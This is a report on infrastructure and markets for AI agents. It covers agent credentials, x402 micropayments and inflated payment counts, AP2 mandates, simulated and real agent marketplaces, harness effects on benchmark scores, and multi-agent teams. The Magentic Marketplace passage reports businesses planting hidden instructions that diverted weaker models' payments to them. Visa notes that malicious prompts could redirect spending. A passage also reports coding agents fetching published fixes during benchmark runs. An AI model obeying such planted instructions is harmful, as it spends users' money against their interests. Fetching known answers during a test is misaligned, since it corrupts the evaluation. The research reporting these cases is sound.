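Certification could make the claims on an Agent Card easier to trust. Zou and colleagues propose that the distributor of each skill sign a credential tied to one agent's identity, so that another agent cannot copy the credential. This would show where the skill came from, but a distributor has a reason to praise its own product. The credentials can carry further endorsements, which would be more informative if the endorser had tested the agent on real work. The paper presents a design and leaves performance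 tests to later work.

Popularity is the most readily available track record, but a weak one. Kraishan found serious warning signs in 7.5% of the most-starred tenth of servers, compared with 18.6% of the second-lowest tenth. In between, the rate rose and fell without a clear pattern, and about half of the scanned servers had no stars. The figures also measure only security, and a secure server can still give wrong answers.

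Records of completed jobs would be more useful if buyers report honestly and the agent stays the same. A good record from June is weaker evidence about an agent whose operator changed its model or tools in July. Kraishan recommends that the registry record each version of a server's tool definitions. It also recommends that clients store a server's address and a fingerprint of its code, and alert the user if either changes. Someone would then have to decide whether each change matters, and for remote services a client may have no code to inspect.

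## Payments and marketplaces for agents

Once the report agent has found a source it trusts, it may have to pay for what it needs. Payment cards work well enough for larger purchases. If a card processor charges 30 cents plus 3% of the price, a $40 news subscription costs $1.50 to process, or less than 4%. At the same rates, a one-cent data request costs slightly more than 30 cents to process, about thirty times its price.

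Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, based on its study with the data firm Artemis, distinguishes two kinds of agent purchase, macro and micro commerce. In macro commerce, an agent books a flight or manages a subscription for someone, and existing card systems can handle the payment. In micro commerce, one program pays another a small sum for data or computing time. In 1997, web engineers reserved status code 402, "Payment Required", for online payments. But fixed card fees made very small payments uneconomic, and websites came to rely on advertising instead.

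Sellers can avoid paying a processing fee on every request by selling credit in advance. A $5 balance would cost 45 cents to process and cover 500 one-cent requests. But somebody has to open the account, and the agent needs a separate balance with each seller. A payment system for tiny amounts therefore saves the most when an agent buys only once or twice from a new seller.

### Paying within a web request

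x402 is an open protocol that puts the old status code to use. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the internet company Cloudflare developed it, and the Linux Foundation now looks after it. Suppose the filings database charges one cent per filing. The report agent requests Acme's latest report in the ordinary way, and the server answers with code 402 and its terms. A simplified, made-up version might look like this:

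```json
{
  "accepts": [
    {
      "scheme": "exact",
      "network": "base",
      "asset": "USDC",
      "amount": "0.01",
      "payTo": "address of the filings database"
    }
  ]
}
```

USDC is a stablecoin, a digital token meant to stay worth one US dollar, and Base is a blockchain, a shared public record of transfers. The agent signs an authorisation to move one cent to the database's address, then resends its request with the signature attached. A service called a facilitator verifies the authorisation and submits the transfer to the blockchain (Hodge, 2026, *Who's Actually Paying?*). The server then delivers the filing. The agent needs a funded wallet but no account with the database.

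The facilitator also pays the blockchain's processing fee, known as gas. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives estimates that work out to about a tenth to a quarter of a cent per payment. That is far less than a card fee, but it is 10% to 26% of the price of a one-cent request, so it matters who covers it. The largest facilitator began charging for each payment in January 2026.

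The blockchain records the payment but not the delivery. If the server takes the cent and returns last year's report, the facilitator doesn't refund it. That hardly matters for a cent, but it might for a $3 debt analysis. x402 also works best when the seller knows the price in advance. Its "upto" scheme allows variable prices, which would suit an analysis of unknown length, but Ling and colleagues found hardly anyone uses it. The eleven addresses that advertise it have earned at most about $1,040 between them.

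### Recording what the user authorised

An agent that can pay without approval could spend its whole balance on the wrong things. Requiring a person to approve each payment prevents this, but if each approval takes thirty seconds and the person earns $30 an hour, it uses 25 cents' worth of their time, nearly as much as the card fee that x402 avoids. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* reports that approval steps in wallets still block automatic small payments.

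The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets a user approve a kind of purchase in advance. Saboo and Overholt show how this works with three signed or recorded documents. The user first sets out an intent mandate, which describes the purchase, lists the permitted merchants, and states when the permission expires. The agent then prepares a payment mandate for one specific order and amount. If the order exceeds the spending limit, the payment mandate stays unsigned until a manager approves it. The third document, a receipt, completes the record. de Santana and Cortiz also describe a cart mandate, which can be used to compare what the user asked for with what the agent put in the basket.

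For the financial report, the user might authorise "recent news about Acme's debt" from one newspaper, up to $5, before midnight. A $2 article would go through, while a $40 subscription would need new approval. But an article about a different company called Acme would also go through, and every signature would be valid. The mandates would make it easier to show afterwards what the user had wanted, but the agent's model would still have to interpret the request correctly.

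AP2 was still at version 0.1 when Saboo and Overholt wrote their guide in March 2026. They describe a spending limit, but the intent mandate in their sample code contains no amount, only a comment about a limit.

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) covers the order itself. A merchant publishes what its shop supports at a fixed web path, and the agent opens and completes a checkout session with the merchant. Each operation carries a unique key so that the merchant can recognise repeated requests and avoid duplicate orders. The July version of MCP leaves this problem to individual tools.

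OpenAI and the payment company Stripe have a rival, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which lets people buy from merchants within a conversation with an AI assistant. The card networks are adapting their own systems too, with schemes such as Visa Intelligent Commerce. These systems cover different parts of a purchase:

| System | Who authorises | Who settles | Who bears a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
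| x402 | The agent, by signing each payment | A facilitator, on a blockchain | In practice the buyer, as there is no automatic refund |
| AP2 | The user, through mandates | A separate payment system | Unsettled, but the mandates provide evidence |
| UCP | The user, if the order includes AP2 mandates | The payment method chosen at checkout | Depends on that method |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The user, during the conversation | The merchant's payment provider | Depends on the payment method |
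| Card schemes | The cardholder, by delegating to an agent | The card network | Existing card rules, which fit agents poorly |

The last column is the least certain. Visa notes that if a malicious prompt redirects an agent's spending, responsibility could fall on the user, the platform that ran the agent, the company that built the model, or the merchant. Card rules are also written for a single clear order that a customer can dispute, which may not exist when agents in a chain pay each other thousands of times an hour.

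### Real purchases and manufactured ones

x402 payments are public, so researchers can count them, but it is much harder to tell what they are for. On the blockchain, an x402 payment looks like any other authorised USDC transfer, as *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains, because the web request that prompted it leaves no trace there.

Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million authorised transfers on Base, worth $44.1 million in total, that went through one of 30 known facilitators between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026. They traced where the wallets' money came from and where it went, and sorted the transfers by what they could establish from these records.

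| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed group of wallets | 21.2% | 54.1% | $23.9 million |
| Internal: payer and recipient belong to the same linked group | 63.8% | 16.8% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed: the money reaches someone outside any known group | 15.0% | 29.1% | $12.8 million |

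Three wallets account for nearly all of the self-payments. In November 2025 they paid themselves 27 million times, then stopped within two seconds of each other. In the largest internal group, 337 wallets sent 31.6 million payments to one address, which returned 98% of the money to the wallet that had funded the 337. The operator's net cost was about $6,900. Such activity can be worth the money because public rankings order services by number of payments.

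Some internal payments may be for real work, for example if one company holds the wallets of many customers' agents. Ling and colleagues therefore give a range for genuine trade between independent parties, from $187,861 to $20.3 million. The upper figure is all the money that is not provably fictitious. The lower figure is the unattributed money that reached a service listed in Coinbase's catalogue. It leaves out unlisted services, and some of it could still come from people testing their own products.

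The catalogue is much less active than it looks. Its 25,163 listings on Base direct payments to only 811 recipients, of which 249 have earned $10 or more. Two recipients account for 77% of the listings and have earned about $2,234 between them. As with the MCP Registry, the number of entries is a poor measure of how many services agents can usefully buy.

The new facilitator fee is a rough test of how a rule change affects payments. The number of payments fell when the fee took effect on 1 January, in the largest sustained drop in the data. Payments averaged about 145,500 a day from January to June 2026, compared with more than two million a day in November. Ling and colleagues can't separate the effect of the fee from that of operators ending their campaigns in the same month. Still, the fall suggests that much of the earlier activity was worthwhile only while it was free. The effect of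 better models can't be tested in the same way, because the payment data don't include which model, if any, was used.

A genuine purchase also may not involve an AI agent, since a simple script can use x402 in the same way. Hodge, writing for the blockchain-analysis company TRM Labs, starts with $52.7 million in payments on three blockchains since May 2025 and removes self-payments, bulk transfers from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. This leaves about $25.6 million, of which 7.5% appears to come from agents under a permissive test. The share falls to 0.6% under a stricter test that also requires activity over several months and either registration as an agent or payments to more than one seller.

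These shares come to roughly $1.9 million and $154,000 over sixteen months. Hodge also reports that agents move about $5,000 to $11,000 a month. That is consistent with the strict test, while the permissive test would give about $120,000 a month. Both tests rely on agents paying varying amounts, so they miss an agent that buys the same filing service at the same price every day.

Other estimates rely on Artemis, which keeps its method for detecting artificial payments private so that operators can't evade it. *x402 on Polygon*, by the crypto research firm Four Pillars, reports that artificial payments averaged 64% of the total between November 2025 and early February 2026. A separate Four Pillars article says the share has fallen from around 90% in the early days to the 20% range. The trade outlet Forkast puts the share at about half, with $28,000 to $40,000 a day in real payments.

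Even figures drawn from the same data firm, Artemis, don't match. Visa's adjusted total for the twelve months to 21 April 2026 is 109.6 million payments worth $15.0 million. CryptoSlate reports a peak of 4.85 million payments in a month, which would add up to at most about 58 million over the same period. The two must use different filters. Visa also describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, although its totals give about 14 cents. By CryptoSlate's count, the monthly value of payments fell from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million in May 2026.

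Even by the higher estimates, agents have spent too little through x402 for it to have added much to AI systems' combined competence so far. Dollar values could understate its importance, since a report's accuracy might depend on a filing that an agent bought for one cent. The estimates also exclude agents' card purchases, which don't appear on a blockchain. The newer Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo, is designed to settle payments in either stablecoins or ordinary money. It handled only about $25,000 in its first few weeks in spring 2026, according to Visa.

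### How agents could change markets

Buyers have to search and bargain as well as pay. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to reduce this work first in markets where people already hire intermediaries or depend on large platforms, such as property and job search. An agent could request dozens of quotes at once and keep watching for a better one. It could also make some purchases worth attempting for the first time, much as a lower coordination cost brought more of the 1,000 tasks within reach.

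How well an agent buys or sells for its user depends on how easily the user can explain what they want. Someone selling a home mostly cares about price and speed, but a buyer may also care about schools, noise, commuting time and many other things, and small errors in describing them can add up to a bad choice. Shahidi and colleagues therefore expect people to delegate decisions that involve simpler preferences first.

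They also argue that agents could make new kinds of market practical. Some market designs work in theory but require everyone to state detailed preferences or prove their identity, which takes people too much time. Agents could do both quickly. This depends partly on better models and partly on shared infrastructure, because an agent can't prove its identity to a stranger unless both accept the same form of proof.

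One of the frictions they predict is congestion. Suppose 100 households each ask three plumbers for a quote, and each quote takes ten minutes to prepare, so the plumbers spend 50 hours on quotes. If agents make asking effortless and each household asks thirty plumbers, the total rises to 500 hours for the same 100 jobs. Plumbers could use their own agents to reply, or charge a few cents per request. A payment system such as x402 would make that charge practical, so new infrastructure could correct a problem that more capable agents had created.

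Sellers may also make prices harder to compare or exploit the rules agents use to choose, as some websites already do with search engines. Users may not notice. MIT IDE's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets* points out that users can't see whether an agent has an incentive to promote sponsored products. Adopting agents may make sense for each buyer and seller even if the market as a whole ends up worse.

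### Designed and accidental markets

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies markets among agents by origin and by permeability. People may design a market deliberately, or it may emerge as agents begin to deal with each other. Permeability is how easily money, goods and disruptions pass between the agents' market and the human economy. A simulation with invented money is designed and almost impermeable. The market that has grown around the payment protocol x402 is highly permeable, because its users pay in a token they can exchange for dollars. It is also emergent, since people designed the protocol but did not plan the market.

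A barrier between the two economies could improve safety by stopping a failure among agents from spreading. The paper predicts that, by default, a permeable economy will emerge by accident. Preventing this would require many parties to act together, but each has reasons to connect its agents to customers who can pay.

The same trade-off affects experiments. Researchers can change one rule at a time in an impermeable market without harming anyone, while a permeable market lets them find out whether people value what the agents buy.

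### Microsoft's simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which AI agents represent both customers and businesses. Each customer wants one to three items, such as particular Mexican dishes, and one or two amenities, such as live music. The customer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with their agents, receives offers and pays. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the researchers ran each experiment five times.

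When an order meets every requirement, the customer gains twice the average price of the items, minus what the agent pays. If the items cost $15 on average and the agent buys them for $13, the customer gains $17. If the restaurant lacks the required live music, the customer loses the full $13. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses.

The first experiment compared two versions of search. In the realistic version, the agent writes its own query and receives pages of ten businesses that match on menu items. In the perfect version, it receives the three businesses that best fit the request. Perfect search helped most models and brought GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash very close to the best possible result, so search had been their main bottleneck. No real registry could offer perfect search, because it relies on the simulation's complete information about what every business sells.

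Results also depended on the model, especially among the weaker ones. The small open models GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b came close to the commercial models with perfect search but fell well behind with realistic search. Good search therefore made up for part of the difference between models. Qwen3-14b did badly with both kinds of search, sometimes stopping before paying, confusing its role, or buying from several businesses without comparing them.

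The researchers also increased the number of search results from 3 to 100. More options led to worse choices, although Shahidi and colleagues suggest that agents could evaluate thousands of options where people have to sample a few. Consumer welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate its ability. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they were offered. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted them all, but its results didn't improve.

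The size of the effect therefore depended heavily on the model, and the market rule alone does not explain the loss. A marketplace could limit the damage by showing fewer results, but only if its ranking put suitable businesses near the top.

With every model, agents accepted the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases and rarely accepted the third, which gave the fastest business a roughly 10- to 30-fold advantage. The least biased result came from GPT-4.1 in a market for building contractors, where it accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. This bias harms customers only when a better offer arrives later, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that it contributed to the losses with longer lists. It also gives businesses a reason to invest in speed instead of better prices.

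Every model in the test showed this bias, so switching between them would not have removed it. A marketplace could hold all offers until a deadline and then show them together. The customer's harness could do much the same by making the agent wait. The paper doesn't test either remedy, so how much welfare they would recover is unknown.

Resistance to manipulation varied much more between models. Some businesses added fake awards, invented reviews, warnings about competitors, or hidden instructions to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. With GPT-4o and two small open models, hidden instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. Choosing a better model solved most of this problem without changing the market rules. A marketplace that checked claims before publishing them might also have protected the weaker models, but the researchers didn't test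 this.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the businesses and customers are invented. Agents also can't learn which restaurants cheated them last time, so the experiments leave out reputation, which many real markets rely on to discourage cheating.

### Anthropic's market for real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents by having them trade people's real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each person's agent got a $100 budget. The agents then advertised and bargained in a Slack channel, and nobody could intervene once trading began. Over 500 items went on sale, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees later met to exchange the goods.

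Anthropic ran three more versions of the market alongside the real one, without exchanging the goods. In the real market and one of the others, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the remaining two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. All four versions had the same rules, so the experiment measures the effect of the model but not of market design.

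Participants with Opus completed about two more deals than those with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and $38 with Haiku. Agents chose their own trading partners, so these figures may overstate Opus's effect on price if Opus also found better opportunities.

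Most of this price advantage is a transfer from one person to another. If both sides of a deal switch from Haiku to Opus, the two estimates almost cancel and the price rises by only 23 cents. The better model is valuable to each user, but its effect on prices doesn't make the group richer. More deals could make the group better off if they moved goods to people who wanted them more. But the real market closed 186 deals, slightly fewer than the average of about 199 in the other three markets, two of which included Haiku. These totals are not clear evidence that a market of stronger models closes more deals overall, even though the stronger agents within a mixed market do close more.

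Participants barely noticed the difference. They rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. This supports the concern that users can't easily judge an agent's work. It also weakens one argument for relying on competition to ensure quality, since people are unlikely to replace an agent if they can't tell that its results are poor.

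An agent's instructions seemed to matter less than which model it used. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or, after accounting for higher asking prices, on their sale price. Participants chose their own instructions, however, so this comparison is less reliable than the one between models, which were randomly assigned. Anthropic notes that the result conflicts somewhat with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that prompting strategies affect agents' performance.

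The agents managed all this without a special negotiation protocol, but Anthropic supplied much of what a market of strangers would lack. It chose the participants, put them all in one channel, guaranteed the payments and arranged the exchange. The buyers and sellers were also colleagues, who had good reason to describe a broken bicycle honestly. The result is therefore weak evidence that capable models need little market infrastructure. Even with this support, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned, which had not come up in his interview of less than ten minutes.

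## How much the software around a single model changes its results

Anthropic's market experiment varied the agents' model but not the rules of the market. In harness tests, researchers vary both the model and the software around it (the harness) while keeping the tasks the same, then compare how much each change affects the results.

A harness is private to one agent, so these results apply to shared infrastructure only by analogy. Shared infrastructure determines which resources an agent can reach, and the harness determines how the agent uses them. Harness tests usually hold access fixed on purpose. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) found that coding agents with web access fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of early trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models. They discarded those runs and cut off the internet to make the comparison fair, but this also removed the kind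 of benefit that MCP or A2A could bring.

### Dividing up the differences

Variance decomposition divides the spread in a set of scores among its possible causes. Suppose model A scores 50 in one harness and 60 in another, while model B scores 70 and 80. Changing the model moves the score by 20 points, and changing the harness moves it by 10. Variance is calculated from squared differences, so the model accounts for 80% of the variance and the harness for 20%.

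Now suppose model B instead scores 80 in the first harness and 70 in the second. Both harnesses then have the same average, so the harness by itself accounts for none of the variance, even though switching it changes each model's score by 10 points. The 20% is now an interaction, meaning the effect of the harness depends on the model. An agent may also pass a task once and fail it the next time, so researchers can repeat each run to estimate how much of the spread is chance.

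*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) applied this method to medical work. It ran five open-weight models in each of five harnesses on 107 tasks, three times each, for 8,025 attempts.

| Type of task | Model | Harness | Interaction | Run-to-run variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculations | 73% | 5% | 10% | 12% |
| Finding a fact in a long patient history | 47% | 25% | 14% | 13% |
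| Data workflows, such as screening clinical trials | 36% | 10% | 14% | 40% |
| Hospital administration in a web browser | 73% | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| Average | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |

Chance accounts for the largest share of the variation in results on the data workflows, slightly more than the model does, probably because success was rare. No combination of model and harness completed more than about a tenth of the workflows.

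Wang and colleagues also divide the variance from switching harnesses by the variance from switching models. With all five models, this ratio is below 1 for every type of task, meaning the model mattered more than the harness. It ranges from 0.18 for calculations to 0.64 for the memory tasks, which involve long patient histories. With only the three main models, the ratio for the memory tasks rises to 1.45, meaning the harness mattered more. None of the five is a leading commercial model, and the ratios could differ for stronger models.

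### What a harness can and cannot fix

Much of the difference between harnesses in the medical tests came from whether the agent gave an answer at all. On the calculation and memory tasks, the share of attempts that produced an answer differed by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses. On questions that every harness answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. With one model, the ZeroClaw harness ran out of time in 50 of 96 calculation attempts.

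Wang and colleagues tested individual features by building a harness in which they could switch off one part at a time. They limited each request to 65,536 tokens. Without summaries of earlier steps, the success rate of the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on browser tasks fell from 44% to about 5%, because the history outgrew the limit in 67 of 72 attempts. The commercial and open-source harnesses, which had larger limits, used summaries in only 2% to 5% of attempts. The importance of a feature can therefore vary greatly between settings.

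They also found that tool search can backfire. Hiding most tools behind a search function improved Claude's results in Anthropic's tests, but in the medical harness, the Qwen model found the right tool and then called it by name instead of through the required extra command. The harness rejected these calls in 95 of 96 calculation attempts, and the model used three times as many tokens for the same score. The problem disappears if the harness lets the model call a tool directly after finding it, as Claude Code does.

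Other errors remain regardless of the harness. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested four models in five harnesses on 156 customer-service cases at a simulated bank. Adding a reviewer, a second copy of the same model that could block an action, reduced rule violations from 9.6% to 6.4%. But the agents often miscounted days when applying the 14-day limit for withdrawing from a loan, and they handled about 67% of those cases correctly with or without the reviewer. The reviewer probably made the same mistake, so a date calculator would probably have helped more.

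### Whether stronger models depend less on the harness

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks, such as updating business records and fixing software. A program checks the finished files and gives credit for each part of a task. The difference in average score between the best and worst harness was 5 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and 39 points for Qwen3.8-27B.

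That model averaged 65 in the OpenCode harness but only 26 in Goose. In the runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, the model repeatedly called a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have. Other models in Goose read the files through the command line instead.

Whether stronger models are generally less sensitive to the harness depends on the definition of success. The correlations below compare each model's average score with how much its results vary between harnesses. A value of −1 would mean that a higher average always came with less variation.

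| Measure of success | Correlation across the ten models | GPT-5.6 Sol, worst to best harness |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | −0.76 | 66.5 to 73.1 points |
| Tasks with at least 80% of the credit | −0.73 | 54% to 58% |
| Tasks with full credit | +0.16 | 23% to 32% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score of the ten models. A strong model may get the main parts of a task right in any harness but leave out a supporting detail in some of them. In one policy-review task, 64 of the 70 combinations of model and harness made the right main decisions, but 21 of the 70 left out a required reference to an exception. If a task counts as complete only when every part is correct, even a strong model's results may depend on the harness.

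Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so part of the variation in full-credit rates is chance. They also chose the best harness for each model on some of the tasks and tested that choice on the rest. This raised the full-credit rate by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points compared with using one harness for every model, but left average scores almost unchanged. The benefit of matching harness to model therefore appears to be real, but much smaller than the 9-point range for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests.

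Very small models may depend on the harness most. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) report that a model with about two billion parameters scored 0.82 out of 1 in their own harness and 0.27 in the best of three others. In the other harnesses, the model usually stopped within two minutes, although it had at least ninety. They designed their harness for small models and tested it on only 18 tasks per model, so the size of the gap is uncertain. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe how developers increasingly train planning, tool use and error recovery into the models themselves, which could make some of the harness's help unnecessary.

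### The harness as the binding constraint

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the harness, the software around a model, often affects results more than the model does. They limit this "Binding Constraint Thesis" to long tasks and leading models of similar ability. A model receives only the context that the harness gives it, and it keeps nothing from earlier steps unless the harness supplies that information again. They conclude that a better model makes fewer errors but doesn't improve the response to them, which depends on the harness.

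The Goose example is evidence against that last step, because recovery from an error evidently depends on the model too. When a file-reading tool was missing, other models in the same harness read the files another way, while Qwen3.8-27B often kept trying to call the tool.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, includes a small version of SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. On that test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in the harness SWE-Agent and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, also a 34-point gap. SWE-Agent was designed for software work, so these gaps are better evidence that an unsuitable harness lowers scores than that choosing carefully among good ones raises them.

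Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that public harnesses differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, so they also ran a controlled experiment. They tested three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The minimal harness had no retries or error recovery and didn't shorten the context. The improved one added retries and shortened the context. The full one also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state.

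| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Switching harnesses produced 7.8 times as much variance as switching models. In a decomposition of the averages in the table, the model accounts for about 3% of the variance, the harness for 88% and the interaction between them for 9%. The design made a result like this likely, because the models had nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard while the harnesses ranged from bare to elaborate.

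They also report that the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between harnesses. Some of those reversals depend on very small differences in score. For example, GLM-5.1 leads Kimi K2.6 by half a point in the minimal harness, a difference of one success in 200 attempts.

### Harness effects and ordinary luck

Liu and Han measured how much of a difference between harnesses could be due to chance. They tested seven models in three widely used coding harnesses, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, repeating a run typically switched the outcome between pass and fail on 13% of tasks. Changing the harness also switched 13%, while changing the model switched 26%.

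Results from a single run can be misleading. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on a larger set of 445 tasks, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points lower than OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Across both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

Liu and Han did find larger effects in particular pairings of model and harness. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks. The deficit with Qwen may arise because OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, doesn't ask the model to continue when a response reaches its length limit. Of OpenCode's runs with Qwen, 34 ended at that limit, and 33 of those failed.

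Costs differed more than pass rates. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much per attempt as OpenCode but did not solve detectably more tasks. Each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. The same budget would therefore pay for about three times as many solved tasks in OpenCode, so a population of agents could do more work even if each agent were no more able.

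Liu and Han's results seem hard to reconcile with those of Zhang and colleagues, since both groups used SWE-bench Verified. mini-SWE-agent is also a minimal harness, with a single command-line tool and no context management, yet its average pass rate across four models on the larger set was within 2 points of Claude Code's. The difference may be because Zhang and colleagues stopped every attempt after 50 steps, and a simple harness may need more steps to reach the same result. In Liu and Han's tests, mini-SWE-agent averaged 141 steps on the hardest tasks with one model.

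### Why the shares disagree

In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, the variance shares changed with the models tested, and the same happens with real results. The scores that Yao and colleagues published are enough to repeat the decomposition with different sets of models:

| Models included | Share for the model | Share for the harness, interaction and chance |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 51% | 49% |
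| Without Qwen3.8-27B | 71% | 29% |
| Without Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B | 31% | 69% |

Qwen3.8-27B has by far the largest harness effect, so leaving it out raises the share attributed to the choice of model. Gemma-4-31B scores about ten points below the remaining models, so leaving it out removes most of the difference between models. Each of the other eight models has the same scores in every row.

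Those eight models average between 66 and 71 points, so they are closer to the case the Binding Constraint Thesis covers, which is models of similar ability. Among them, switching harnesses produces 0.96 times as much variance as switching models. This fits the weaker form of the thesis, that the two effects are often comparable, but is far below the ratio of 7.8 in Zhang and colleagues' own experiment.

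The choice of harnesses matters in the same way. A study of three well-developed products will find smaller harness effects than one that includes a harness with no error recovery. Variance shares are also of little use for the next-improvement reading, because they leave out the cost of each change. Nor do they help much with the growth reading, because models released within a few months of each other show little of the past two years' progress.

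### Two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, show both rapid improvement in models and a large harness effect. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%, although people can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on the same semi-private set of games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, costing $26,000, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, costing $19,000.

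According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning state between requests and shortens long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work. With the Standard harness, a model that works out a rule of the game but doesn't write it down may have to work it out again.

The technology news site TNW reports in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. TNW also reports that, on the cases Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast in the adapter.

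A widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW, which had also repeated it, points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so 55 points of the gain came from the better model and the other 37 from the change of harness. The 0.5% from March belongs with the Standard scores, but that comparison is exact only if the harness hasn't changed since.

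Sol, an older model, also improved with a better harness. OpenAI reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that retaining Sol's reasoning and shortening long conversations tripled its scores. The same gain would have raised Sol's official score from 7.8% to about 23%. The better harness would then add about 16 points with Sol and 37 with Astra, while switching from Sol to Astra would add 55 points in the Standard harness and about 77 in the better one. On this estimate, the newer model contributed more than the harness whichever change came first, but the harness was the main obstacle left once Astra existed.

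The harness effect could be much larger. Strands Agents, a vendor of agent software, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in the vendor's harness, against an official score of 30.16%. If both scores came from the same games under the same rules, the harness alone would have added about 70 points to a weaker model. Without an independent test, the claim is too uncertain to outweigh ARC Prize's own measurements.

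Astra's gain also came from a component unlike shared infrastructure. The adapter relies on OpenAI's own way of preserving its model's reasoning, and a competitor's agent couldn't use that stored reasoning unchanged. A common protocol could carry notes that a model writes in ordinary language, but Astra already had such notes in the Standard harness.

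## When several agents do better than one, and when they do worse

A single agent can carry its notes from one step to the next, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3. In a team, each agent has its own context and has to message the others with anything they need to know. A team can work in parallel and check its own results, but it spends part of its budget on communication.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, by researchers at Google and MIT, compares single agents with four kinds of team. It tests 260 configurations, combining these five arrangements with nine models and six benchmarks, although one model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks. The study keeps prompts, tools and the total computing budget the same, so each agent in a team has less computation to work with than a single agent would.

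| Arrangement | How it works | Extra turns compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything in one loop | None |
| Independent | Three agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them | 58% |
| Decentralised | Three agents read each other's answers and debate for three rounds | 263% |
| Centralised | An orchestrator divides the task among three agents, over up to five rounds, and combines the results | 285% |
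| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs the agents, who can also message each other | 515% |

A turn is one cycle of reasoning and response. Single agents averaged 7.2 turns and hybrid teams averaged 44.3. The paper also calls the percentage increase in turns "communication overhead", but independent agents exchange no messages and still need 58% more turns than single agents, so the increase includes duplicated work.

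### Financial analysis and Minecraft

The effect of a team depended heavily on the task. These are average success rates across the models:

| Benchmark | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (questions about companies) | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | about 21% | 31.9% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
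| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
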